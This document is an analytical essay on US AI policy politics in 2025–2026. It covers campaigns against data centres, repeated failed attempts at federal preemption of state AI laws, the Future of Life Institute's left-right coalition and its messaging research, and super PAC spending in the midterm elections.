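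Voters in some states can also propose statewide laws, so this is not the only lever. Conserve Ohio is collecting signatures for a constitutional amendment against data centres above 25 megawatts, which it hopes to put to voters in 2027. Another group could use the same procedure to propose compulsory testing of frontier models, though this would be much harder than a campaign in one town. By mid-November Conserve Ohio's organisers thought they had about 150,000 signatures, and they will probably need more than 459,000, according to WVXU's *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers* (2026).

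Blocking data centres gives people bargaining power over national law only if they would allow construction in exchange for that law. Baurichter apparently would not, and many of his neighbours might settle for cheaper electricity. A town council cannot offer the industry permission to build across the country in return for a federal testing requirement. Congress could, and the Sanders–Ocasio-Cortez bill proposes a version of that bargain, along with many other conditions. Safety advocates could use local bans for the same purpose only if they persuaded the people campaigning for them to demand something about AI models as well. None of the 21 Ohio questions included such a demand. Some politicians already combine the two causes. William Lawrence, who won a House seat in Michigan after campaigning mainly against local data centres, also called for a pause in AI development.

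## How populists helped to block a federal override of state AI laws

States can regulate AI companies as well as the buildings those companies put up, and since 2025 Donald Trump and his allies in Congress have tried several times to stop them through preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. By early December 2026 Congress had not passed such a law, although Republicans had controlled both houses throughout. This was partly because right-wing populists opposed it alongside child-safety groups, unions, governors who wanted to keep their powers, and safety advocates who wanted to save the state laws on frontier models. These groups only had to agree that a particular clause should not pass.

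### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House passed Trump's main tax and spending bill by a single vote. One clause would have barred states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a populist Republican from Georgia, voted for the bill but later said that she had not known about the clause and would have voted no if she had, which would have defeated the bill.

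Ted Cruz led the Senate effort to add a clause overriding state AI laws. More than 260 state legislators called the idea "reckless", and state attorneys general and privacy groups also objected (Quinlan 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked congressional leaders to leave the states' authority alone. Child-safety groups did not want to lose state protections when Congress had passed so few of its own. Steve Bannon campaigned against the clause, which he saw as a favour to the technology companies. Safety advocates had a narrower worry, that California and New York would be unable to enforce the frontier AI laws they were still working on.

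On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it. The margin exaggerates Republican opposition, because even Cruz voted for removal once he had clearly lost. Democrats and their allies held 47 seats, so they needed only four Republicans to make a majority.

Josh Hawley, an open opponent, and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee were two of them. Blackburn had negotiated a compromise with Cruz that cut the ban to five years, but she abandoned it the night before the vote and helped to lead the amendment that struck out the clause. She said the measure could let Big Tech go on exploiting children, creators and conservatives. The populist right therefore supplied about half of the Republican votes that opponents needed. Other Republicans had different reasons, such as loyalty to their governors. Without Hawley and Blackburn, the leadership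 might have found enough votes for the five-year version.

### The defence bill

Republican leaders tried again in November 2025. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, wanted to put a ban on enforcing state AI laws into the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence policy bill that Congress passes every year. A member who disliked the ban would have had to vote against the whole bill to stop it. Trump supported the plan on his social network, saying that 50 separate state regimes would let China catch up and that some states were trying to produce "Woke AI".

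Quinlan quotes Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference, a civil rights coalition, who thought the plan had nothing to do with defence and showed what the industry's lobbying money was for. Ron DeSantis called it a subsidy to Big Tech. In *The federal government is becoming an agent of AI chaos*, published while the bill was still before Congress, Michael Kleinman wrote that officials were acting "at the behest of a handful of Silicon Valley executives" while House members were hearing about the harm that chatbots had done to children. Kleinman works for the Future of Life Institute, whose main concern is catastrophic risk, but his complaints here were those of the populists and the child-safety groups.

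The attempt failed, as Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) notes. Party leaders left the clause out of the final bill, so neither chamber voted on it separately, and no vote count shows how much the populist right contributed. Its members had shown in July that they would break with the leadership on this question, which was probably one reason the leaders left the clause out.

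### Trump acts without Congress

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365. It told the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court, and told the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered onerous. States with such laws would also lose access to the "non-deployment" funds in a $42.5 billion federal broadband programme, which is the money left for purposes other than building networks.

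Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the technology industry welcomed the order, while Democrats and "some MAGA Republicans" opposed it. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, threatened to sue. Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), argued that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. He is right that an order cannot repeal a statute. But threats of lawsuits and smaller grants can persuade a state to repeal or weaken its own law, and the populists in Congress had no vote they could use to prevent that.

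The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, tried another route in July 2026, when it voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement about when federal law already overrides a state AI law. A law like Colorado's would be "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). EPIC replied that the FTC has no power to preempt state law. A policy statement only sets out how an agency interprets the law, and a judge may disagree, but the Justice Department's lawyers could still cite its argument.

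### Concessions to the opponents

Only Congress can settle the matter, so in March 2026 the White House published a framework for legislation that offered several of the opponents something they wanted. Lennett (2026), in *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*, lists its protections for children, for consumers' energy bills, and for people whose voice or likeness is copied with AI. States would also keep their general consumer laws and their zoning powers, including the power to decide where data centres go. In return, Congress would override state AI laws that "impose undue burdens". Safety advocates were the only part of the 2025 coalition to whom the framework offered almost nothing. It opposed any new federal body to regulate AI, and none of the protections Lennett lists deals with severe risks from frontier models.

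Blackburn had released her own draft, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, two days earlier. She rejected what she called "AI amnesty" but wanted to turn Trump's executive order into law and create "one rulebook" for the country, according to her office's *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). She had helped to defeat preemption in July 2025 and was proposing it nine months later. Her objection had mainly been to preemption without federal protections. The 2025 proposal would have freed the industry from state laws without imposing federal ones, whereas her draft set federal protections for the children, creators and conservatives she had mentioned then, and added communities.

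### The FRONTIER Act

The most serious attempt was the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on 4 June 2026. For three years it would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but left states free to regulate how people and companies use them. In exchange, the largest developers would have had to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and undergo outside audits every six months.

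Many safety advocates rejected the offer. Brad Carson, who also heads Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), said the draft would turn a floor under state laws into "a federal ceiling", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked that the draft addressed loss of control but thought it protected too little to justify overriding the states. MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* reports that Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, opposed any attempt to "tie the hands of states" in protecting working people. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *US Federal*.

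On 16 June, 203 state legislators wrote to Congress to demand that it drop the override. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) counts 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent. The party split is nearly even, but the letter is weak evidence of populism because any state legislator has an interest in keeping the power to legislate. Michael Moore, a state senator in Trahan's state of Massachusetts, feared for the state's consumer and data privacy protections.

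Obernolte and Trahan then split the draft into 11 bills and put its safety rules into the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July. The override now covered what developers must disclose about catastrophic risks, outside audits of those risks, and incident reports. States could still pass laws to protect minors, regulate the use of AI and apply their general laws to AI companies. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had criticised the June draft, supported the new bill. Trahan welcomed its support in a statement published by Capitol Releases.

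This divided the opponents. Child-safety and consumer groups had secured most of what they wanted to keep, but the bill would still override the state laws that safety advocates valued most. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), from the office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, names the laws in California, New York and Illinois as the clause's targets. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, ARI acknowledged that the sponsors had answered some criticisms but objected that states would lose their powers immediately and permanently, while the market for audits would take years to set up.

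Safety advocates also had more to lose by blocking the new bill. The text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), published by Trahan's office, would let the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order could last 45 days and a final one 90, with renewals if the danger continued. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on those grounds by any other means. That would end some of the improvised control that Trump's officials exercised over Anthropic's Mythos and deny Bannon the strong executive power he wants.

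Trahan moved further after the midterms. On 19 November she released a summary of a revised bill with "floor preemption", which would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported ten days later that the full text was still unpublished. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), Obernolte had hoped in September for a committee hearing in November and thought the pieces of his package might be ready for a floor vote in December. None of the pieces had reached the House floor at that point, so the populist right had not voted on them.

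### What would happen to New York's law

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, helps show how these proposals differ. It requires large frontier developers to produce safety plans and incident reports.

| Proposal | What New York could enforce | Federal rules in its place | End of the override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium (House version, 2025) | Nothing in the RAISE Act | None | July 2035 |
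| Three-year clause (draft of June 2026) | The federal rules, through its attorney general | Safety plans, incident reports, audits every six months | After three years, along with the federal transparency and audit rules |
| FRONTIER Act (text of July 2026) | Perhaps nothing in the RAISE Act, depending on what "new" means | Similar duties, with a federal power to suspend models | No end date |
| Floor preemption (proposal of November 2026) | Whatever protects people more than the federal rules | The federal rules, as a minimum | No end date for weaker state laws |

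The moratorium would have left the RAISE Act unenforceable for its first eight and a half years, and federal law would not have required anyone to publish a safety plan during that time. The Senate's version tied the moratorium to broadband funding, so New York could perhaps have kept its law by giving up some of that money.

Under the three-year clause, companies would have had 15 days to report most serious incidents, instead of the 72 hours New York allows. The limit would have been 24 hours if someone was in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Companies would also have had to admit outside auditors, which New York's RAISE Act does not require. If Congress did nothing, the federal rules would have lapsed after three years and New York could have enforced its own again.

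The July text of the FRONTIER Act would last until Congress changed it, though people still argue about it as if it had a three-year limit. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, told a panel on 1 December that "three years is a lifetime in AI", as Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. A ban with no end date should concern him more. The bill forbids states to adopt or enforce laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in the three subjects it covers, but it doesn't define "new". If the word means obligations that a state creates after the bill passes, the RAISE Act would survive, because New York enacted it in 2025. If it means any duty that the federal bill does not itself impose, New York could no longer enforce the RAISE Act's 72-hour deadline. The sponsors clearly intended to displace the New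 York law, but a judge would start with the text and might not consult their summary.

The bill could also stop state enforcement before its own rules are in place. If the override reached the RAISE Act, New York would have to stop enforcing that law on the first day. Officials would have 180 days to write the federal rules for safety plans and for licensing auditors, and the largest companies would not have to hire an auditor until a year after the government had licensed the first suitable one.

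A floor would remove most of this difficulty but raise the question of how to decide which law is more protective. A court that compared the laws clause by clause would let New York keep its 72-hour deadline if the federal deadline were longer. If the court instead compared the laws as wholes, a company could argue that a federal law with audits and a power to suspend models protects people better than the RAISE Act. If the court agreed, New York would lose the deadline along with the rest of the act. Trahan will have to choose between the two methods in the final text or leave the choice to judges.

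### The case for one national standard

The chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast notes that the estimate depends on the association's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. If preemption sped up adoption only a little, most of the saving would disappear. The complaint about the number of state AI bills has more substance. The same analysis counted 1,134 bills introduced by state legislators in 2025, of which 131 became law.

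Matt Schruers, the association's president, gave a better argument at the December panel. Some state laws require online services to check users' ages, while others restrict the personal information that services could use to do it. States may also define an AI product differently, and a small company that cannot afford lawyers in every state may withdraw from some of them. Schruers said that preemption was not an end in itself and that companies need a "harmonized national approach".

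His examples come mostly from consumer law, and frontier laws conflict much less. The laws in California and New York impose their most extensive duties only on very large companies, so they do not burden small firms. A company that reports an incident within 72 hours will usually have met California's 15-day deadline too. But the number of frontier laws is growing, and if each state demanded its own audit of the same model, companies would spend a lot of money repeating the same work.

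There is also a case for a national standard that has nothing to do with the industry's convenience. An AI-assisted biological attack would not stop at a state border, and the federal government has classified intelligence and specialist staff that no state can match. Even Fiefia, who firmly opposes broad preemption, told the panel that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states keep responsibility for children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. Many safety advocates would accept that division if the federal rules were strong, but they fear losing the state laws first and then finding that the federal ones are weak or badly enforced.

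Floor preemption addresses that fear but denies the industry much of what it wants. Companies would have to accept federal audits and still follow any stricter state rules. Butler suggested that Congress could instead achieve uniformity by matching the strongest state protections nationwide. States would then have little reason to go further, and courts could resolve direct conflicts in the ordinary way. The idea is sensible, but it requires Congress to pass stronger rules than any it has passed so far.

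### Agreement on what to stop

People with different aims can block a clause in Congress by voting the same way once, but to replace it they have to agree on a text, and these people do not. Blackburn wants a single federal rulebook. The AFL-CIO opposes preemption of state authority over AI in any form. Hawley wants compulsory federal testing. Fiefia would leave catastrophic risk to Washington, while ARI wants to protect the states' power to act on it. Some governors who defended their right to regulate AI may not want to regulate it.

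Blocking a federal override also has a drawback when no federal safety law exists. A commentary from LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that the government was caught off guard by a powerful model and had to improvise, using legally doubtful powers and giving the affected company no due process. The commentary calls for legislation to fix this as soon as possible. The successful efforts to protect state laws have so far left this problem unsolved.

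A victory in Congress may do little to protect a state's AI law. Senators preserved Colorado's right to have one in July 2025, but the state later replaced the law it had. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 dealt with discrimination by systems that help make important decisions about people, such as whom to hire. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, and the Justice Department both sued. Before any court had ruled, legislators rewrote the law, and on 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed a replacement that relies mainly on giving people notice. EPIC said the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits had added to earlier pressure for change, as businesses had complained about the original law from the start and Polis had signed it with reservations.

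In 2026, CCIA asked Connecticut Governor Ned Lamont, also a Democrat, to veto a broad AI law, but he signed it. Outside pressure does not always succeed, and a governor's own views matter a great deal.

Fiefia's bill in Utah, HB 286, offered something to both populists and safety advocates, so its failure is a problem for anyone who expects the two groups to legislate together. The bill would have made the largest frontier developers publish a safety plan, and also a child protection plan if minors were likely to use their chatbots. Companies would have had to report safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and whistleblowers could have sued. It passed a House committee with no votes against it. Then, on 12 February 2026, the White House wrote to the Republican leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband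 Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill died in the Senate, and Keith reports that Fiefia withdrew it.

In the U.S. Senate, Hawley and Blackburn had suffered little for defying the White House, because nearly every other Republican ended up voting with them. Utah Republicans, by contrast, would have had to pass a bill that the president's staff had singled out for rejection. Fiefia's attempt to pass it did not stop him from winning a June primary against a sitting Republican state senator, Dan McCay, with 69.5% of the vote, although a local primary depends on many things besides AI. He plans to bring the bill back in the coming session as a member of the state Senate, where it died.

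## How safety groups took up populist messages and allies

Populists and safety advocates fought preemption together without sharing a programme. The Future of Life Institute, a safety organisation, has tried to give them one. Its best-known earlier effort was the open letter of March 2023, which asked AI laboratories to pause for six months. That letter and the extinction warning that laboratory leaders signed two months later both relied on the reputations of their signatories, and neither led to a pause. Since October 2025 the institute has sought allies with large followings and talked more about jobs, children and the power of technology companies.

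### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute published its very short *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025. The signatories "call for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to last until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can proceed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in".

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* describes the signatories as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists many of them. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, signed alongside Steve Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck. So did Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, several evangelical leaders and Prince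 Harry. The newsletter reported more than 50,000 signatures, and the total later passed 70,000, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō.

The text doesn't specify who decides when scientists agree, and "public buy-in" could mean an opinion poll, a referendum or an act of Congress. The two conditions give scientists and the public a veto each, so Bengio and Bannon could each sign for the sake of the condition he cared about. The demand also doesn't define superintelligence. The preamble describes systems that outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while Hardin's press release for the institute says "most". A machine that beat everyone at two-thirds of such tasks would meet only the second definition.

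Even the word "prohibition" meant different things to different signatories. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about losing control of AI, said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and merely required adequate safety measures. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar later proposed a bill that would impose a permanent ban, whereas the Statement would let developers go ahead once they had met its conditions.

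The institute released a national poll at the same time. In it, 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation, and 5% supported the existing unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, claimed on this basis that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". To reach that number, he had to count people who were unsure and people who wanted fast development with some rules as opponents of the race.

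### From extinction to jobs, children and billionaires

The 2023 warning named only one danger, extinction. The preamble to the Statement lists "human economic obsolescence" first, then losses of freedom, dignity and control, and extinction last. A voter who finds extinction far-fetched can therefore have another reason to sign.

In January 2026 the institute went further and brought about 90 political, religious and community leaders to a Marriott in New Orleans. None of them knew who else was coming until they walked into the room, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026). The guests included church leaders, conservative academics, union officials, progressives who had once drafted Sanders to run for president, and commentators from Trump's movement.

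The meeting led to the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which the institute published on 4 March. AFP's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) counts 34 principles under five headings: human control of AI, concentrated power, the human experience, personal freedom and the duties of companies. Extinction, the main worry of safety advocates, has no heading of its own, but they can pursue it under the first. Sanders can attack billionaires under the second, and a pastor can talk about family life under the third. Principles this broad do not commit any of them to a particular law.

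The institute again commissioned a poll for the Declaration, surveying 1,004 likely voters. More than eight in ten backed human oversight of AI and wanted companies held accountable for harm, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). The pollsters asked people to choose between opposing statements, one of them for a "fast-and-loose" approach that few would defend in those words. The result shows that the coalition's language is popular, but it is poor evidence of support for any rule that has drawbacks.

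The institute also started Protect What's Human, a multimillion-dollar campaign for federal and state AI rules. Five days after the Declaration, Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, directed state agencies to work with the institute on a training course for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm, both concerned with AI companions. The institute had spent a decade on extreme risks, but its partnership with DeSantis was on a subject far from the testing of frontier models.

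Safety advocates came late to some of these subjects. Jasmine Sun recalls in her newsletter, jasmi.news, that she told people in AI safety in early 2025 that she was interested in AI's effects on work. They brushed her off with remarks such as "I don't worry much about short-term harms." She adds that some of their organisations have since "changed their tune" and sought unusual allies who will fight for a pause. Unions and parents' groups that remember the earlier indifference have some reason to wonder how long the new interest will last.

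Something similar happened in Britain on a smaller scale. PauseAI, an international group that campaigns against frontier development, marched through London in February 2026 with Pull the Plug, a new group that wants legally binding citizens' assemblies to decide how AI develops. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reports that Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion, helped start Pull the Plug. About 300 people came, compared with a few dozen at a PauseAI protest the previous summer. Some feared human extinction, but others talked about data centres and water, or about software that copied their illustrations. One speaker, who had won a court case against Apple over its app store, hardly mentioned AI.

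### Sanders and Bannon on one stage

The Pro-Human Assembly in Washington on 15 September 2026 was the coalition's most prominent event. Nearly 300 people filled a hotel ballroom, about as many as had marched in London, according to WYSO's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026). The speakers included members of Congress, clergy and the actors Ashley Judd and Joseph Gordon-Levitt. Parents whose children had died by suicide after talking to chatbots also took part. Axios had announced that Jacob Coxon would appear. He had just resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives".

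The Assembly shared the Declaration's principles as a platform but had no common bill. Sanders promised legislation to ban superintelligence permanently, and hoped that Trump and Xi Jinping would negotiate a treaty to pause advanced AI. Bannon, who spoke directly after him, told the audience "We're not doomers" and called for curbs on exchanges of chips, technology and knowledge with China. He also wanted to remove all Chinese nationals from American laboratories. WYSO reported "little sign of agreement" between the two men on how to regulate AI.

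The members of Congress were just as divided. *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common* (Janssen, 2026) reports that Casar received the loudest applause when he said, "We ban AI systems that are too powerful for humans to control." Lori Trahan, whose FRONTIER Act would rely on outside evaluators and a power to suspend models, spoke at the same event. Chip Roy, a very conservative Republican from Texas, wanted to put "humans first" but mostly asked questions. According to CBS News' *In Washington, unlikely bedfellows like Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon talk*, he said that pro-free-enterprise friends in his party had scolded him for raising the subject at all.

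Roy also wondered whether Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who had called for a slowdown three days earlier, might really want a monopoly. Many safety advocates had waited years for a leading executive to call for a slowdown, but in a populist coalition his support was a reason for suspicion. Such suspicion makes it harder for advocates to work with a company that wants rules.

Attention to the issue did increase. Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI the next day, according to *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026). Common Dreams reported that Sanders had also arranged a briefing for that day with Hinton, Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, a safety researcher who had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face. The House was preparing to vote on its bill to protect households from the cost of powering data centres. WYSO describes that bill as an acknowledgement of voters' anxiety about AI.

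### Which messages move people to act

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, set out to test what safety groups should talk about. Its Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, described a "mobilization gap" in which most people tell pollsters they are worried about AI but very few act on it. The researchers proposed to show different people messages about different harms, such as job losses, AI warfare, surveillance and extinction, then measure what they said they would do and whether they took a real step such as signing a petition.

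In March 2026, Social Change Lab reported a trial that randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms, then measured how willing they were to act. The team had registered its plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick a flattering analysis afterwards. On the resulting index, environmental harm scored 100, job loss 58 and harm to human relationships 38, while human extinction came last with 14.

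The scores rank the harms, but they are not percentages of people. A little over a quarter of all participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end, so a score of 100 cannot mean that everyone acted. The scores also do not show that environmental harm moved seven times as many people as extinction did. Still, the share who signed was much higher than the 3% in the experiment by Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, in which people had to sign on Change.org. Much of the difference may come from how easy it was to sign.

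The organisation receives funding from the Climate Emergency Fund, and its founder worked extensively with Extinction Rebellion. Random assignment and a registered plan protect against much of the bias these ties might cause, but not against the text about the environment being better written than the one about extinction.

 

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 respondents and found that jobs and children had the most power to mobilise people, while existential risk did worst in every demographic group. Existential risk was the weakest message in both studies, but the strongest message differed, so campaigners cannot tell from them which subject works best.

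A message can also frighten people without giving them anything to do. Transformer reports other research by Social Change Lab in which autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make people see AI as a threat. By contrast, people worried about a planned data centre nearby can attend a meeting about it.

Talk of extinction does not seem to harm other causes, though researchers in AI ethics had feared it would. Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today's AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes* describes experiments with more than 10,000 people. Those who read about future catastrophes became more worried about them, but no less worried about bias, disinformation or lost jobs. This is evidence against the charge that warnings of extinction distract the public, but it does not address whether they distract legislators.

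Warnings of extinction may also work better on politicians than on voters. A three-person team at ControlAI, a British campaign group, used warnings of catastrophe to persuade more than 100 parliamentarians from different parties to back AI safety measures publicly. The trial tested members of the public, so its results are no reason for advocates to change what they tell legislators in private.

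### The case for a popular movement

Supporters of the strategy argue that safety groups need many voters behind them, because companies can pay for lobbyists and a researcher with a good argument has little to offer a politician who fears losing an election. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* proposes that campaigns about everyday harms would make AI more salient to voters and so create "policy demand" for structural measures against AI's risks. Safety groups would then have public support when they asked for audits or testing. The study tested only the first part of this theory, whether the messages sway people. The House's electricity bill suggests that politicians can satisfy the demand with measures other than the ones safety groups want.

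Safety groups' access to both parties is easier to demonstrate. They would have found it hard to get a partnership with DeSantis, a briefing hosted by Sanders and signatures from Bannon and Rice with a research paper. Influence has also run from safety groups to populists. Sanders had earlier criticized AI mainly over its effects on workers and the power of billionaires, but at the Assembly he warned that machines could surpass human intelligence and escape control. Axios places him with the "doomers" on this question. Safety advocates cannot prove that they changed his mind, but he now makes their central argument to audiences they could not reach.

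Popular allies also give the institute some protection from the charge of elitism. CNA's *US right-wing media figures, tech pioneers call for superintelligent AI ban* reports that Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and technology investor, supported the institute in its early years. An opponent could easily present it as one group of rich technologists quarrelling with another. That is harder when union officials and pastors make the same demands, provided they helped write them and were not just invited to sign.

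### The case against it

Allies may want laws that have little to do with severe risks. Sun expects most people who regulate or protest against AI from now on to care less about AI itself than about how it affects their existing beliefs and plans. An essay published in Common Dreams a week after the Assembly illustrates her point. It calls AI "Exhibit A" in the public's anger at a rigged system, then quickly turns to tax loopholes, weakened unions and welfare cuts. It also describes Sanders and Bannon as demanding "a stop to AI", which is more than either had asked for.

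Simple messages can push out technical ones. Casar's sentence about banning uncontrollable systems fits on a sign more easily than a proposal to license auditors. But somebody still has to decide which systems are uncontrollable, and a politician who has promised a ban may find it embarrassing to vote for audits instead. Defenders of the strategy answer that campaigners can make the issue impossible to ignore while specialists draft the bill. This works only if the campaigners accept the specialists' compromises, which they have not had to do so far.

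Founders can also lose control of a movement. Sun, writing days after two attacks on Sam Altman, called the new political forces "stronger, more diffuse, and more volatile" than any before them in AI policy. She credits Anton Leicht, another AI policy writer, with taking these dynamics seriously when it was unpopular to do so. It took less than a year to go from the Statement's conditional prohibition to a permanent ban with prison terms, and the institute could not stop its allies from going further than its text.

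Sun's own analysis contains the best reply. She thinks it is largely too late to manage the public's view of AI, and that people who feel powerless will use whatever leverage they can find. If she is right, safety groups cannot prevent a backlash by staying out of it, and can only decide whether anyone inside it will ask for rules about models. Lurken makes a more hopeful argument, telling Transformer that campaigners do not have to treat present harms and future dangers as competing concerns.

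Britain's Online Safety Act gives some support to the hopeful view. Much of the public pressure behind it came from cases such as that of Molly Russell, a teenager whose death a coroner attributed partly to harmful online content. Parliament responded with broad duties and a regulator to enforce them, and the government has since extended the act to AI chatbots. Anger about one kind of harm can therefore produce an institution that later deals with others. But this extension still concerns harm that people suffer online, and requiring a company to test whether an unreleased model could help someone make biological weapons would go much further.

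### What would count as success

Signatures and joint appearances require little of the participants. A better sign of success would be a bill that binds frontier developers, names its enforcer, and attracts votes from populists in both parties. The most meaningful votes would come from Republicans who went against Trump's wishes and Democrats who accepted testing without also getting a tax on billionaires. Trahan told reporters at the Assembly that Trump's opposition made things harder for her Republican colleagues, though she still expected legislation to move within weeks. By early December the House had not voted on her bill.

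The coalition could also succeed through grassroots campaigns. If the people collecting signatures against data centres in Ohio added a demand for model testing, the coalition would have brought an existing movement to support safety rules, rather than only making use of its anger.

No safety law enacted so far can be confidently traced to the coalition. Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 a month before the Statement appeared. New York's legislature had also passed the RAISE Act by then, and Kathy Hochul later signed a weaker version. Trump's June order on voluntary testing followed the Humans First letter, which an official of the institute had signed, but the order is better explained by the capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos. It also requires nothing of companies. The Florida partnership is a direct result of the institute's new approach, and it produced a training course and a reporting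 form.

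## Campaign money and the 2026 midterm elections

Groups that had failed to get a safety law through Congress also tried to change who sat in it, as did investors who wanted fewer rules. Both spent most of their money through super PACs, American political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. The populist committees' targets all lost in November 2026, and some campaigners took this as proof that voters punish politicians who side with the AI industry. But Democrats did very well that year, so many of the targeted candidates would probably have lost anyway.

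### How a single-issue super PAC works

A single-issue super PAC cannot afford to campaign against every legislator who disagrees with its position. Its organisers instead raise a very large fund and spend much of it on defeating one prominent opponent, hoping the others will stay silent. Suppose 50 members of Congress are considering supporting an AI safety bill, and a super PAC can spend $10 million against five of them. None of the 50 knows who the five will be, so all have a reason to hold back. The organisers also run smaller campaigns for friendly candidates in both parties, which gives them allies whichever party wins.

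The cryptocurrency industry showed how this could work in 2024, when it spent $40.2 million to help a Republican unseat Sherrod Brown, an Ohio senator sceptical of cryptocurrencies (Lang, 2024, *US congressional races where crypto is hoping for big payoffs*). Brian Armstrong, head of the crypto exchange Coinbase, boasted that year that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career".

Campaign spending can influence AI policy even when voters don't care about the issue, because legislators know who paid for the advertisements, whether or not voters do. The advertisements often don't mention AI. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) reports that the largest pro-industry AI committee planned to talk about subjects such as immigration and economic opportunity. Popular Information's *The AI industry’s $100 million play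 to influence the 2026 elections* notes that one of the committee's first advertisements praised Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, as a "Trump Conservative" and did not mention AI.

These committees usually have high win rates, but those rates are weak evidence of their influence. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, describes a "back the winners" strategy, in which a committee spends small sums on candidates who are almost certain to win. It can then claim credit for their victories and expect some gratitude. In 2024, 82% of the candidates one crypto advocacy group endorsed had at least a 75% chance of winning.

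### Three networks and their backers

Leading the Future, which started in August 2025, is the main industry-backed network. Venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, together gave $25 million, according to Gage. The network wants light regulation and a single federal law that overrides state AI laws. It supports Democrats through a committee called Think Big and Republicans through one called American Mission.

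The network's donors have a business interest in AI regulation. Andreessen and Horowitz's firm has invested billions of dollars in AI start-ups, and OpenAI would have to obey any law on frontier models. But the donors also wanted allies in both parties, which caused trouble with President Trump. Popular Information quotes a person familiar with Trump's thinking who called the network's hiring of a Democratic operative "a slap in the face."

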